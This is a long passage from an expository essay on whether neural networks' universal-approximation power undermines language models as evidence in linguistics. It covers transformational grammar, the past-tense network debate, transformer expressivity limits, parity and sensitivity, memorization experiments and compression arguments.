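Geoffrey Sampson replied in a 1973 paper, "The Irrelevance of Transformational Omnipotence", that the proof concerned the wrong thing. A grammar's weak generative capacity is the set of strings it generates, while its strong generative capacity also includes the structures it assigns to them. In Sampson's view, only the structures matter, and the proof does not show which ones a grammar should assign. Stirk finds this too easy, because there are endless ways to generate the same sentences if any type of rule is allowed. He compares the resulting debates to astronomers' debates about rival systems of epicycles, a version of the comparison that critics now make with neural networks.

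Other linguists restricted the rules. Peters showed, also in 1973, that transformational grammars generate only recursive languages if every clause in the deep structure must leave at least one trace in the finished sentence. Stirk notes that the grammars linguists had actually proposed already met this condition, with harmless exceptions. By the 1980s, Chomsky's theory had dropped the powerful deletion rules. A moved phrase now left behind a silent marker, and a constraint called subjacency limited how far it could move in one step. Berwick shows that neither the canoe sentences nor an earlier proof of unlimited power is a problem for this version. Embedding a canoe sentence in another of the same kind adds one silent element, whereas under the old theory it at least doubled the deep structure, so ten embeddings multiplied its size by more than a thousand.

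Around the same time, Chomsky and others proposed that languages differ in the settings of a finite number of parameters, such as whether verbs come before or after their objects. Thirty parameters with two settings each would allow about a billion core grammars. They mainly wanted to explain how children learn, but a finite list is also a hard bias that rules out nearly everything the *Aspects* theory permitted.

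*Aspects* itself contained an answer of another kind, eight years before the proof. Chomsky proposed an evaluation measure, which ranks the grammars compatible with what a child has heard, and the child adopts the highest-ranked one. Roughly, the measure favors the grammar that takes the fewest symbols to write down in an approved notation. Chesi (2025), in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, discusses two tiny grammars that Chomsky compared in 2021:

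G1: X → Y W B, X → Y W

G2: X → B W Y, X → Y W

If Y is a verb, W its object and B a phrase of place, G1 allows "read books in the library" and "read books", while G2 allows "in the library books read" and "read books". The two grammars are equally long, but Chomsky thinks only G1 explains anything, because it treats the phrase of place as optional. Chesi answers that a measure of length can capture this too, since using parentheses for optional elements shortens G1 to X → Y W (B) and leaves G2 unchanged. However, this preference for G1 depends on the notation. A sign meaning "the same symbols backwards" could have shortened G2 instead, so choosing a notation amounts to a hypothesis about what learners find natural.

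An evaluation measure is a soft bias over a space of grammars that may be far too wide. It excludes no grammar, so a learner whose data ruled out every higher-ranked candidate would adopt the prime-number language. But it can still yield strong predictions about what a child will conclude from limited evidence. If, in a probabilistic version, each extra bit of length halves a grammar's initial probability, a grammar 20 bits longer than its rival starts out about a million times less probable. To catch up, it needs 20 sentences to which it assigns twice the probability its rival does.

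### Does the parallel help neural networks?

Chesi uses this history against Collins and others who dismiss neural networks because they are universal approximators. He argues that one could dismiss the phrase structure grammars of Chomsky's early work on the same grounds, since unconstrained rewriting rules can carry out any computation. Much of that work consisted of looking for the right constraints, and Chesi thinks researchers could do the same with network architectures.

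Anyone who thinks that an evaluation measure rescued the *Aspects* theory accepts that a theory can permit almost anything and still have content, provided it ranks what it permits. They therefore cannot use the simplest version of the flexibility argument, that a neural learner should be rejected merely because some setting of its parameters would fit any language. A linguist who never accepted the evaluation measure, and welcomed the proof as a reason to abandon transformations, can consistently reject both the *Aspects* theory and the neural learner.

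The parallel also does not show that networks have the right preferences, or any useful ones. Generative linguists responded to the charge by narrowing their theory for decades, and they stated the new constraints explicitly enough to check them against particular languages. A network's preferences follow from its architecture and training procedure, but researchers cannot infer them as directly and have to measure them. Until they do, a defender who appeals to those preferences is like a linguist who promises an evaluation measure without stating it.

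### Reversed words and the past tense

In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. Its input units represented sequences of three phonetic features from the verb's stem, and its output units represented the same kinds of sequences in the past tense. Each of the 460 input units was connected to each of the 460 output units, for a total of 211,600 connections. Training strengthened an output unit's connections from the active input units when that unit was wrongly off and weakened them when it was wrongly on. After about 200 passes through 420 verbs, the network produced "looked" from "look" and even "went" from "go". During training, it made some of the errors that children make, such as adding the regular ending to irregular verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that children need not learn a rule for the past tense,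 or even discover that there is one.

Pinker and Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, objected that the network could learn rules found in no human language. Their main example was reversing a word, which turns "pit" into "tip" and "brag" into "garb". To learn to copy a word, the network must strengthen the connection from each sequence ABC to the output unit for ABC and leave that unit's other 459 connections at zero. To learn to reverse a word, it must strengthen the connection from ABC to CBA instead. All connections start at zero, so both tasks require the same amount of change. Pinker and Prince derived this from the network's design and did not report a simulation. The argument is convincing because nothing in the wiring marks an input unit and an output unit as standing for the same sounds, so any other one-to-one pairing of input and output units would have been just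 as easy to learn.

They argued more generally that a network that can learn any correlation between features does not model human learners, because human languages use only a narrow selection of the correlations available. For example, no language has one past tense for verbs about man-made objects and another for verbs about natural ones, although people notice that difference easily.

But Pinker and Prince also found the network too weak. It often failed to add the regular ending to unfamiliar verbs, and it produced blends such as "slept" for the past tense of "slip". Its coding scheme could not distinguish *albal* ("straight") from *albalbal* ("ramrod straight") in the Australian language Oykangand, because both contain the same set of three-sound sequences. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought that faulting networks for both their limits and their power sounded like a catch-22.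 For this network, though, the two complaints are compatible, because its learning biases made an impossible rule easy to learn and an ordinary English rule hard.

McClelland (1988), in *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence*, accepted that Pinker and Prince had "amply documented" the model's shortcomings. He traced part of the problem to the lack of intermediate layers between input and output, and hoped that newer networks with such layers would do better. Pinker and Prince doubted it. In *Pinker & Prince Reply (short version)* (1988), addressed to Harnad, they warned against generalizing the networks into "universal devices that can explain nothing" without reference to the rules they happen to implement. A longer letter sent the same day cited a test by Egedi and Sproat, who had built a network with three layers, a different learning procedure and a different way of coding sounds.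 Although an extra layer lets a network represent more functions, Pinker and Prince reported that this network's successes and failures were virtually identical to those of the original.

Pinker and Prince therefore rejected something close to Premise 3. They praised Rumelhart and McClelland for choosing a network with particular strengths, and held that psychologists could learn from both its success with irregular verbs and its failure with regular ones. In their view, people store irregular forms in an associative memory and apply a default rule to the rest.

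Three decades later, Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, found that modern networks overcome most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms without simplifying the task. This is a strong answer to the charge that networks are too weak to learn the past tense. Greater power alone does not answer the charge about reversal, because a more powerful network might also learn impossible rules more easily.

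### Networks that fit results nobody obtained

In 1988 the psychologist Dominic Massaro made a purer version of the flexibility charge, arguing that networks with hidden units (those in intermediate layers) can simulate both results that people produce and results that they do not. Summing up that work in *Connectionist Models of Speech Perception* (1991), Massaro calls these networks "superpowerful" and concludes that nobody can falsify them.

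A simpler network had failed an informative test. Six native speakers of Mandarin identified each of 49 artificial syllables as one of four words. The syllables varied in seven steps between two vowels and in seven steps between two tones. A network without hidden units added the evidence from the vowel to the evidence from the tone, and could not give any word a probability above 0.5. To see why in a simplified case, suppose the vowel and the tone both match one word perfectly. That word scores 1 + 1 = 2, the two words that match on only the vowel or only the tone score 1 each, and the last scores 0, so the best word gets 2 out of 4, or one half. Massaro's own model multiplies the evidence, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the best word can reach a probability of 1. This model fitted the listeners' choices much better. A network with enough hidden units could have matched them too, but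 Massaro argues that it could also have matched the additive pattern, which the listeners did not produce.

McClelland's article appeared in the same journal issue as Massaro's criticisms and answers them, though it was not written as a reply. McClelland agrees that nobody can test the connectionist framework itself, since it is a formal system for building models, and engineers could even build an ordinary digital computer out of its units. Experiments test particular models, each with its own architecture and training. This is a fair defense, but it does not protect a researcher who keeps adding hidden units until the model fits. A model's agreement with people's responses is also weak evidence if it was trained to match those responses. Rumelhart and McClelland trained their network on correct past tenses, so it was not trained to make the childlike errors it produced.

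Michael McCloskey argued in 1991 that a network could read words aloud as people do and still be neither a theory of reading nor a simulation of one, if it were so complicated that its builders could not say how it worked. He compared such a network to an animal model in biology, which scientists can take apart more easily than a human being, and held that a theory has to come from studying it. Futrell and Mahowald now defend language models in much the same terms. Goldsmith (1998) likewise held that scientists, not models, put forward theories, though models help to develop and test them. If that is right, theorists still have work to do once a network fits the data, but the network may be worth studying.

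### What a theory prefers

In both disputes, the way to make progress was to ask how a theory ranks the possibilities it permits, as well as which ones it permits. The evaluation measure gave the *Aspects* theory a ranking, and later constraints reduced what the theory permitted. Pinker and Prince worked out which patterns the past-tense network favored from its wiring. They objected that reversing a word was exactly as easy for the network as copying one, not just that the network could represent reversal. People can learn to reverse words as a game, and a general-purpose computer can do it in one line of code. Another network might be able to do both and still learn copying far sooner, which is why researchers have since trained language models on reversed text.

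## What the approximation theorems prove

Premise 1, that a neural sequence model can fit any target, gets much of its credibility from mathematics, and Collins rests the flexibility argument directly on that mathematics. Since 1989, mathematicians have proved that many classes of neural networks are universal approximators, and nobody disputes the proofs. But the theorems concern what some network in a class could compute, and the best known of them do not involve data or training.

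### For every target, some network

George Cybenko proved one version in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved another the same year. They studied networks with a single layer of hidden units. With N hidden units, such a network computes

g(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + c_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here x is the input, a list of numbers. The w's, b's and c's are the parameters, and σ is a fixed S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The theorem is that for every continuous function f on a closed and bounded domain and every tolerance ε > 0, there are a number N and parameter values for which g(x) differs from f(x) by less than ε everywhere on that domain.

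The idea is easiest to see with a single input. If w is large, each unit produces an almost vertical step, and b determines where the step occurs. Adding the steps together makes a staircase. A staircase with ten levels stays within 0.05 of the line f(x) = x between 0 and 1, and one with a hundred levels stays within 0.005. A fine enough staircase can follow any continuous curve as closely as desired.

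The order of "for every" and "there are" matters, because no single N works for all targets. Twenty steep units make at most twenty steps, which cannot follow a wave with a thousand peaks. A language model of fixed size is limited in the same way. If the smallest GPT-2 stores each of its 124 million parameters in 32 bits, it has about 2 to the power of 4 billion possible settings. There are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, and so 2 to the power of 10⁴⁷ ways to sort them into grammatical and ungrammatical. Nearly all of these ways are therefore beyond the network at any setting, so a network of fixed size cannot literally fit "any target". But almost all of them are patternless lists, so this count does not show that any language of interest to linguists is out of reach.

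The theorems also cover only a bounded domain. A sum of S-shaped curves levels off in both directions, so a network that matches x² between 0 and 1 will be badly wrong at 1,000.

A further problem is that a learner sees only some of the target function's values. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example. A function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and a learner has observed that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), reduced to its remainder on division by 19, also fits the three observations and gives f(0) = 9. In all, 19¹⁶ functions fit, and they divide equally among the 19 possible values of f(0). A class that contains all of them offers no reason to choose one, so the choice has to come from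 the learner's inductive bias.

Finally, the theorem is about the existence of good parameter values. Gradient descent might never reach them.

### Versions for sequences

The 1989 theorems concern networks with a fixed number of inputs and no representation of word order. Language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Their attention layers give each position a weighted average of information from other positions, and their feed-forward layers transform each position separately. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved a universality theorem for this design in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* For any fixed sequence length n, any continuous function from n vectors to n vectors on a bounded domain, and any tolerance, some transformer approximates the function with an average error within that tolerance,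 provided it receives information about the tokens' positions.

Their proof builds the transformer in three stages:

1. Feed-forward layers divide the space of possible inputs into small cubes and treat all inputs in a cube as the same.
2. Attention layers give each token a number that is unique to its whole context. The "I" in "I am happy" gets a different number from the "I" in "I am Bob".
3. More feed-forward layers turn each of these numbers into the required output, one case at a time.

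The result is in effect a lookup table with an entry for every possible input. It can reproduce any pattern because it stores each output separately instead of exploiting regularities, but it is enormous. If each token is a single number and the cubes divide its range into ten intervals, there are 10¹⁰ cubes for sequences of ten tokens and 10²⁰ for sequences of twenty. The number of layers in the construction grows at a similar rate, whereas the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers. Yun and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no construction can use substantially fewer parameters.

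Fixing the length also removes much of what linguists want to explain. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, that every language is finite if its strings have a maximum length. A finite language can be described by a list instead of a grammar, and the differences between kinds of grammar disappear.

*Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré, September 2026) proves a theorem that covers sequences of every length with one transformer. It treats longer sequences as increasingly fine samples of the same smooth curve, such as a physical signal recorded over one hour. The target must also approach a single rule as the sampling becomes finer, a condition the paper proves is necessary. Text does not fit the assumption of a smooth curve, because adding words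 to a sentence does not sample it more finely, and neighboring words can have very different vectors. In the paper's experiments, physical signals supported the smoothness assumption, in contrast to the vectors for text. The paper describes its universality results as "expressivity guarantees, not guarantees of learning".

They prove a separate bound on learning, which assumes that training finds the best-fitting network of a suitable size. Even then, the error bound falls slowly as training data increases. If each token is represented by one number and the smoothness is 1 on their scale, going from a million training sequences to a trillion lowers it by only about 14 percent.

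### Unlimited memory and unlimited time

Other theorems compare networks with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a fixed set of numbers forward, so it has to keep its whole memory in the digits of those numbers. For instance, it can store the list 1, 0, 1, 1 as 0.1011 and add a 0 to the front by dividing by ten, which gives 0.01011. A list of a million bits takes a million digits. Real networks store each number in 16 or 32 bits, so they run out of room almost immediately.

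Jorge Pérez and colleagues later proved a similar theorem for transformers. Strobl and colleagues explain that the transformer in this proof has unlimited precision and receives each position's number i together with 1/i and 1/i². It attends only to the best-matching positions, whereas an ordinary transformer averages over all positions. It can also produce any number of intermediate symbols before it answers. Under these assumptions, transformers can recognize every recursively enumerable language, the same class that Peters and Ritchie proved the transformational grammars of *Aspects* can generate.

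Yun and colleagues note that universal approximation and Turing-completeness do not imply each other, though people often conflate the two under the word "universal". Universal approximation concerns continuous functions on a bounded domain, while Turing-completeness concerns strings of symbols of any length and depends on idealizations that no physical network satisfies.

### What a transformer cannot compute in one pass

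Under more realistic assumptions, theorists have proved upper limits on what transformers can compute. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) let the precision of each number grow only with the logarithm of the input's length and allowed no intermediate steps between reading the input and answering. They proved that a family of shallow circuits can simulate any such transformer. Each gate in these circuits counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a threshold. The number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length, while the longest path from input to output stays below a fixed number of gates. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. The limit arises because transformers process all tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers, which also makes them fast to train. According to *Transformers in Uniform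 TC⁰* (2024), the limit holds even at precision far beyond what is practical.

One problem that probably lies outside the class involves five cups in a row and a list of rearrangements to apply in order. The task is to decide whether every cup ends up where it started. A simple machine can do this by tracking which of the 120 possible arrangements it has reached. But each arrangement depends on the one before, and a circuit of fixed depth probably cannot solve the problem for lists of every length. Strobl and colleagues compare the problem to interpreting phrases like "the child of the enemy of Ann", where each noun leads from one person to another.

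The result is only probable because it depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the neighboring class NC¹. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results that an unreleased OpenAI model produced by October 7, lists many theorems in computational complexity but no proof of this conjecture. The limits are also asymptotic, so they do not rule out success on short inputs.

Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that practical transformers are "far from being universal or all-powerful". Taken literally, this contradicts Premise 1 for transformers that answer in one pass. It helps defenders of language models less than it seems to, because the limits differ from those of human language. The set of cup lists that restore the original order is a regular language, the simplest of the standard types in Chomsky's hierarchy of grammars, whereas transformers can in principle recognize correctly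 nested brackets of several kinds, which require a more powerful type of grammar. Futrell and Mahowald accordingly deny that transformers' success with language comes from the limits on what they can express. Merrill and Sabharwal say the limits might help learning by narrowing the hypotheses, but that they have no evidence for this.

A transformer can solve more problems if it can write out intermediate steps, as chatbots do when they reason before answering. Each new symbol requires another pass through all the layers, and that pass can use everything written so far, so the depth of the computation grows with the number of steps. If the number of steps may grow polynomially with the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If the number of steps is unlimited, they are as powerful as Turing machines. In linguists'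 experiments on agreement, GPT-2 computes the probability of the next word in a single pass, so the limits on transformers without intermediate steps apply.

### Parity

A transformer may be able to represent a pattern and still hardly ever learn it. The standard example is parity, which means deciding whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is even. The string 1011 has three 1s, so the answer is no. The problem is in TC⁰, and in 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak designed a transformer by hand that solves it for strings of every length, but they found that training did not produce such a solution. In an earlier experiment that Strobl and colleagues cite, transformers failed to learn parity for strings of 2 to 50 bits. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) says that transformers consistently have difficulty with parity on long inputs. Recurrent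 networks learn parity easily and then solve it for longer strings than they trained on.

An attention layer can easily compute the proportion of 1s in a string. But in a string of 1,000 bits, a proportion of 0.500 means the number of 1s is even and 0.501 means it is odd, so the answer has to switch a thousand times as the proportion rises from 0 to 1. If a small change in the parameters shifts the switching points by 0.001, every answer is wrong.

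In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved that something similar happens in any transformer that computes parity. Their central concept is sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change a function's answer on a given string. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings of a given length. For strings of 100 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 100, because every flip changes the answer. The function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1. The majority function, which reports whether more than half the bits are 1s, has an average sensitivity of about 8, because a flip can change the answer only when the string has about as many 1s as 0s.

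They then measured how fragile a solution is. Suppose a transformer answers +1 or −1. Shift all its parameters slightly in a random direction and take the average squared change in its answers. This is the sharpness of the solution. As inputs become very long, and apart from a correction that shrinks as the network gets wider, Hahn and Rofin's theorem gives

sharpness ≥ average sensitivity / length

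The right-hand side approaches 0 for the first bit and for majority as strings get longer, so the theorem predicts no difficulty with them. For parity it stays at 1, however small the shift. The squared change would be 1 if the shifted network output 0, halfway between odd and even, for every string.

When attention averages over n tokens, changing one of them normally alters the result by only about 1/n. To compute parity, where every bit is decisive, the network must magnify these differences, which it can do with layer normalization. Layer normalization divides a vector by the spread of its entries, so if the spread is almost zero, small differences become large. But a slight change in the parameters makes the spread a little bigger, and the magnification collapses. The parameter settings that compute parity are therefore isolated, surrounded by settings that compute much less sensitive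 functions. Gradient descent, which moves in small steps, is unlikely to find one.

Hahn and Rofin tested these predictions by training transformers on one length at a time, from 4 to 30 bits. The sharpness of the parity solutions rose steadily with length, while for majority and the first bit it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. Some networks learned parity on 25 bits, and their sharpness jumped at the same moment that their error suddenly dropped. In another experiment, networks were trained on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, labeled by a random function, and then labeled the rest. The functions they learned were less sensitive than the ones that produced the labels. So the bias affects how transformers generalize, as well as whether they learn parity.

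Writing out intermediate steps removes the problem. After each bit, the network can write the parity of the string so far, which for 1011 gives odd, odd, even, odd. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new bit, so its sensitivity stays low however long the string is. With these steps, sharpness was still low at lengths of around 300.

Later work has applied the same reasoning to other functions. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* identifies multiplication and finding a median as tasks whose sensitivity also grows in proportion to input length. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) notes that parity is hard to learn even though transformers can express it, and connects such functions to larger parameters and a more sharply curved loss.

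### Is human language low in sensitivity?

Futrell and Mahowald suggest that this bias helps transformers with language, because human languages are mostly low in sensitivity too. No known language requires its words to contain an odd number of some sound, although a very simple grammar could express such a rule. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that a function with low sensitivity usually has redundant information in its input. Redundancy helps a listener who misses a word. There are exceptions, such as "not not not not not not wearing a tie", which a listener can interpret only by working out whether the number of negations is even. But people rarely say such things and find them hard to understand.

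The parity results are strong evidence that transformers do not learn every pattern equally easily. Their relevance to linguists' disputes depends on which rules are being compared. After the phrase "the keys to the cabinet near the doors", the verb agrees with "keys" under the English rule and with "doors" under the nearest-noun rule. Both rules have a sensitivity of 1, since changing the number of only one of the three nouns affects the verb, so a preference for low sensitivity would not favor the English rule over the other. It would favor either rule over one that made the verb plural whenever the number of plural nouns was odd, since a change to any of the three nouns would then affect the verb. The altered English of Kallini and colleagues, which puts a number marker four words after the verb, is not obviously more sensitive than English. Futrell and Mahowald also attribute to language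 models a bias toward patterns that relate nearby words, which might distinguish some languages that sensitivity does not.

The theorem is limited to very long inputs, but a sentence seldom has more than a few nouns. Hahn and Rofin studied encoders, which read a whole string at once, and left open whether the same holds for networks like GPT-2 that predict each token from those before it. They analyzed the shape of the loss but not the path training takes through it. They also caution that a preference for low sensitivity is not always an advantage in real-world use.

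### Histograms and Gaussian kernels

Methods much simpler than neural networks are also universal approximators. A histogram divides the range of inputs into cells and stores one value for each. With small enough cells, it can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired. Yun and colleagues begin their proof by replacing the target function with one of this kind.

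A histogram for language would be a table with a row for every possible run of ten tokens, recording how often each token came next. Given enough text and long enough runs, such tables can approximate the statistics of any language, possible or impossible. But the ten-token table has about 10⁴⁷ rows, and a trillion tokens of text would fill at most one in 10³⁵ of them. A new sentence will often lead to an empty row, and the table doesn't connect that row to the rows for similar sentences.

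Gaussian kernel methods do use similarity. They place a bell-shaped bump on each training example and add the bumps together, so an example has more influence on inputs close to it. Jooyoung Park and Irwin Sandberg proved in 1991 that networks built from such bumps are universal approximators. How well these networks predict depends on whether nearby inputs have similar answers.

Parity is whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, so strings that differ in one bit always have opposite answers. Suppose a learner has seen the correct answers for seven of the eight three-bit strings and must predict the answer for 000. It takes a weighted vote among the seven, halving a string's weight for each bit that differs from 000. The three strings with one 1 add 1/2 each to "odd", the three with two 1s add 1/4 each to "even", and 111 adds 1/8 to "odd". "Odd" wins by 1.625 to 0.75, although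 000 contains no 1s and is even. The vote is wrong whichever string is missing, for strings of any length and bumps of any width, because the nearest neighbors always have the opposite parity. If the missing string is added to the training data, the same method gets all eight right, so it can fit parity perfectly even though it always fails on a single unseen string.

Histograms, kernels, recurrent networks and transformers are all universal in some sense, so universality cannot explain why transformers write fluent English and histograms do not. It also cannot establish that a transformer's success is uninformative. Premise 2 requires a learner that would have fitted any target, and the kernel method shows that a universal approximator can fail to fit new data from some targets.

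The theorems support the more modest conclusion that, up to any fixed length, some transformer can represent English, and the same is true of each of its impossible variants. A linguist who believes that human languages obey absolute limits therefore cannot cite the success of transformers as evidence that the architecture has those limits. Any bias transformers have toward human languages is a matter of degree, and finding it requires training them on both human and impossible languages.

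## Why fitting everything is not predicting everything

A learner that can fit any training data may still fail to predict new data from all but a tiny fraction of possible sources. Experiments with image classifiers show that modern networks easily memorize their training data, and a counting argument shows that no learner can predict most sequences. Premise 1, that a neural sequence model can fit any target, is therefore plausible for training data but false for new data.

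### Networks that memorize random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether successful networks generalize because they cannot memorize their training data. They used two standard collections of labeled photographs, CIFAR10, with 50,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, with about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. They replaced every training label with a random one, so that a picture of a dog might be labeled "airplane". They then trained the same kinds of network on the random labels, with the same settings as for the original labels.

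The table gives the percentage of images that each network labeled correctly. The first four networks, which have 1.2 to 1.7 million parameters, labeled images from CIFAR10, and the last labeled images from ImageNet.

| Network | True labels, training images | True labels, new images | Random labels, training images | Random labels, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
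| Small AlexNet | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3 | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The CIFAR10 networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly. On new images they did no better than guessing, which is right 10 percent of the time with ten classes. No learner could have done better, because there was no pattern to find. Training took longer than with the true labels by only a small constant factor. The networks could also memorize labels for images of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks memorized those and still learned something from the rest. Their accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

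Memorizing does not require a large network. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n images of d numbers each. Their cropped CIFAR10 images had 2,352 numbers each, so 102,352 weights are enough for all 50,000 images. The small Inception network has 16 times as many weights.

So we learn very little from a perfect fit to the training labels. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) write in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* that performance on the training data may reveal "nothing at all" about performance on new data. Premise 2 of the flexibility argument, that a fit is uninformative if the learner would have fitted any target, applies fully here. But when the labels were real, the same small Inception network classified about 86 percent of new images correctly. Guessing would almost never reach even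 12 percent on 10,000 images, so this result is overwhelming evidence that the real labels depend on what the images show.

The experiments also ruled out the explanation that the networks generalize because they can in effect learn only simple functions. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, such networks would have failed to fit the random labels in training. The networks in the table also generalized without regularization, which means techniques that discourage complicated solutions, for instance by penalizing large parameters. Regularization raised Inception V3's accuracy on new ImageNet photographs from 60 to 78 percent, but the network still memorized 91 percent of the random labels with two of the techniques switched on.

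### Why no learner can predict most sequences

Prediction is related to compression. A model that predicts one symbol at a time gives each sequence a probability, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to the symbols in turn. The probabilities of all sequences of a given length add to 1. These probabilities define a code, in which a sequence with probability P gets a codeword of −log₂ P bits, rounded up. A sequence with probability 1/64, for example, takes six bits. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can tell where each one ends.

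The Kraft inequality limits how short the codewords can be. If their lengths are L₁, L₂ and so on, then

2^(−L₁) + 2^(−L₂) + … ≤ 1

If we toss a fair coin repeatedly and record the results as 0s and 1s, the chance that the record begins with a particular codeword of length L is 2^(−L). The record cannot begin with two different codewords, so these chances add up to at most 1. Conversely, a code exists for any set of lengths that meets this condition. A predictor's code lengths always meet it because the predictor's probabilities add up to 1.

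It follows that few sequences are predictable:

1. There are 2^n binary sequences of length n, and each takes n bits to write out in full.
2. Suppose the code shortens M of them by more than k bits. Each of these has a codeword of fewer than n − k bits, so it adds more than 2^(−(n−k)) to the Kraft sum.
3. The sum is at most 1, so M must be less than 2^(n−k).
4. Dividing by 2^n, the code shortens fewer than a fraction 2^(−k) of the sequences by more than k bits.

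With k = 20, that is fewer than one sequence in a million. For sequences of 1,000 bits, fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ allows a saving of more than 100 bits, a tenth of its length. The argument applies to every learner chosen before the data arrive, whatever its size, including one that retrains itself after each symbol. The ability to memorize data does not help, because the learner has to predict each symbol before seeing it.

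Take an English text of 10,000 tokens, about as long as a short story, in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Without any prediction, each token takes 15.6 bits and the whole text takes 156,000. Now let a network with random initial parameters read the text once, predicting each token and then adjusting its parameters. Suppose it averages 14 bits per token over the first 1,000 tokens, 12 over the next 2,000 and 10 over the last 7,000. The code for the text has a length of

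14,000 + 24,000 + 70,000 = 108,000 bits,

which is 48,000 bits shorter than the original. The receiver does not need a copy of the trained network, because the same learner, starting from the same parameters, will make the same predictions while decoding. The final loss of 10 bits per token would suggest a length of only 100,000 bits. The other 8,000 are the cost of learning, since the network predicted badly at first.

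Someone might instead train the network on the text repeatedly until it predicted every token with near certainty. Its final loss would be almost zero, but the receiver would also need the trained network to decode the text. At 32 bits per parameter, the smallest GPT-2 takes about 4 billion bits, some 25,000 times as many as the text. We can therefore distinguish memorizing from predicting by also counting the bits needed to describe what the network learned.

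By the counting argument, the learner in the example could save 48,000 bits on at most one in 2^48,000 token sequences of that length, so its success shows that the text belongs to a very small minority. But this minority may still contain up to 2^108,000 sequences, enough to include text in languages that nobody speaks. It includes English written backwards, because a program can undo the reversal with one extra instruction. Computer code and music are compressible too. Success at prediction shows that language has structure the learner can find, but not which theory of that structure is right.

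The result still makes Premise 1 of the flexibility argument untenable for new data. But it leaves open whether the learner would predict equally well in all the languages that a given dispute is about, because those languages may all belong to the compressible minority.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems support a similar conclusion by averaging over all possible targets. If every target counts equally, every learner's average accuracy on unseen cases is no better than chance, so a learner that does better than chance on some targets must do worse than chance on others. By the counting argument, the targets on which a learner does very well must also be rare.

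When the task is parity and only one string is unseen, the Gaussian kernel method always gets that string wrong. Yet it misread only 1.2 percent of new handwritten digits when Zhang and colleagues tried it without regularization in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), an updated version of their paper. The method relies on similarity, and similar-looking digits usually have the same label.

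A learner cannot acquire its first inductive bias from experience either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule that turns any number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. On the first three days the inputs are 4, 8 and 11, and only creatures that return the input unchanged survive. If every possible rule was equally common at the start, one in 19 survivors will give the right answer to a new input on the fourth day, the same share as without selection. Selection helps only if some rules were more common than others at the start, for example because simple mechanisms arise more easily.

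Learning can still work because real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible ones. Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, argue that the problems people care about share a lot of structure and that the biases of neural networks suit it. They measure this structure using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Nearly all possible sequences have no program much shorter than themselves, but such sequences are rare in practice. The argument depends on the networks' biases matching real data, which has to be checked separately for human languages.

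### How very flexible networks generalize

Textbooks used to teach that a model's error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as the model becomes more flexible. A model that is too simple misses the pattern, and one that is too flexible fits the noise. In the late 2010s, researchers found that the error often falls a second time if they keep adding parameters to a model that can already fit all its training data. In this pattern, called double descent, the largest models may predict better than any of the smaller ones.

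A linear model shows how extra parameters can help. Suppose the only training example has four features, each equal to 1, and the right answer is 2. The model multiplies each feature by a parameter and adds the results. The parameters (100, −98, 0, 0) fit the example, and so do (½, ½, ½, ½). Gradient descent that starts from zero raises all four parameters equally until each is ½. If the next example has the same features except the second, the equal parameters predict 1.5, while the first set predicts 100.

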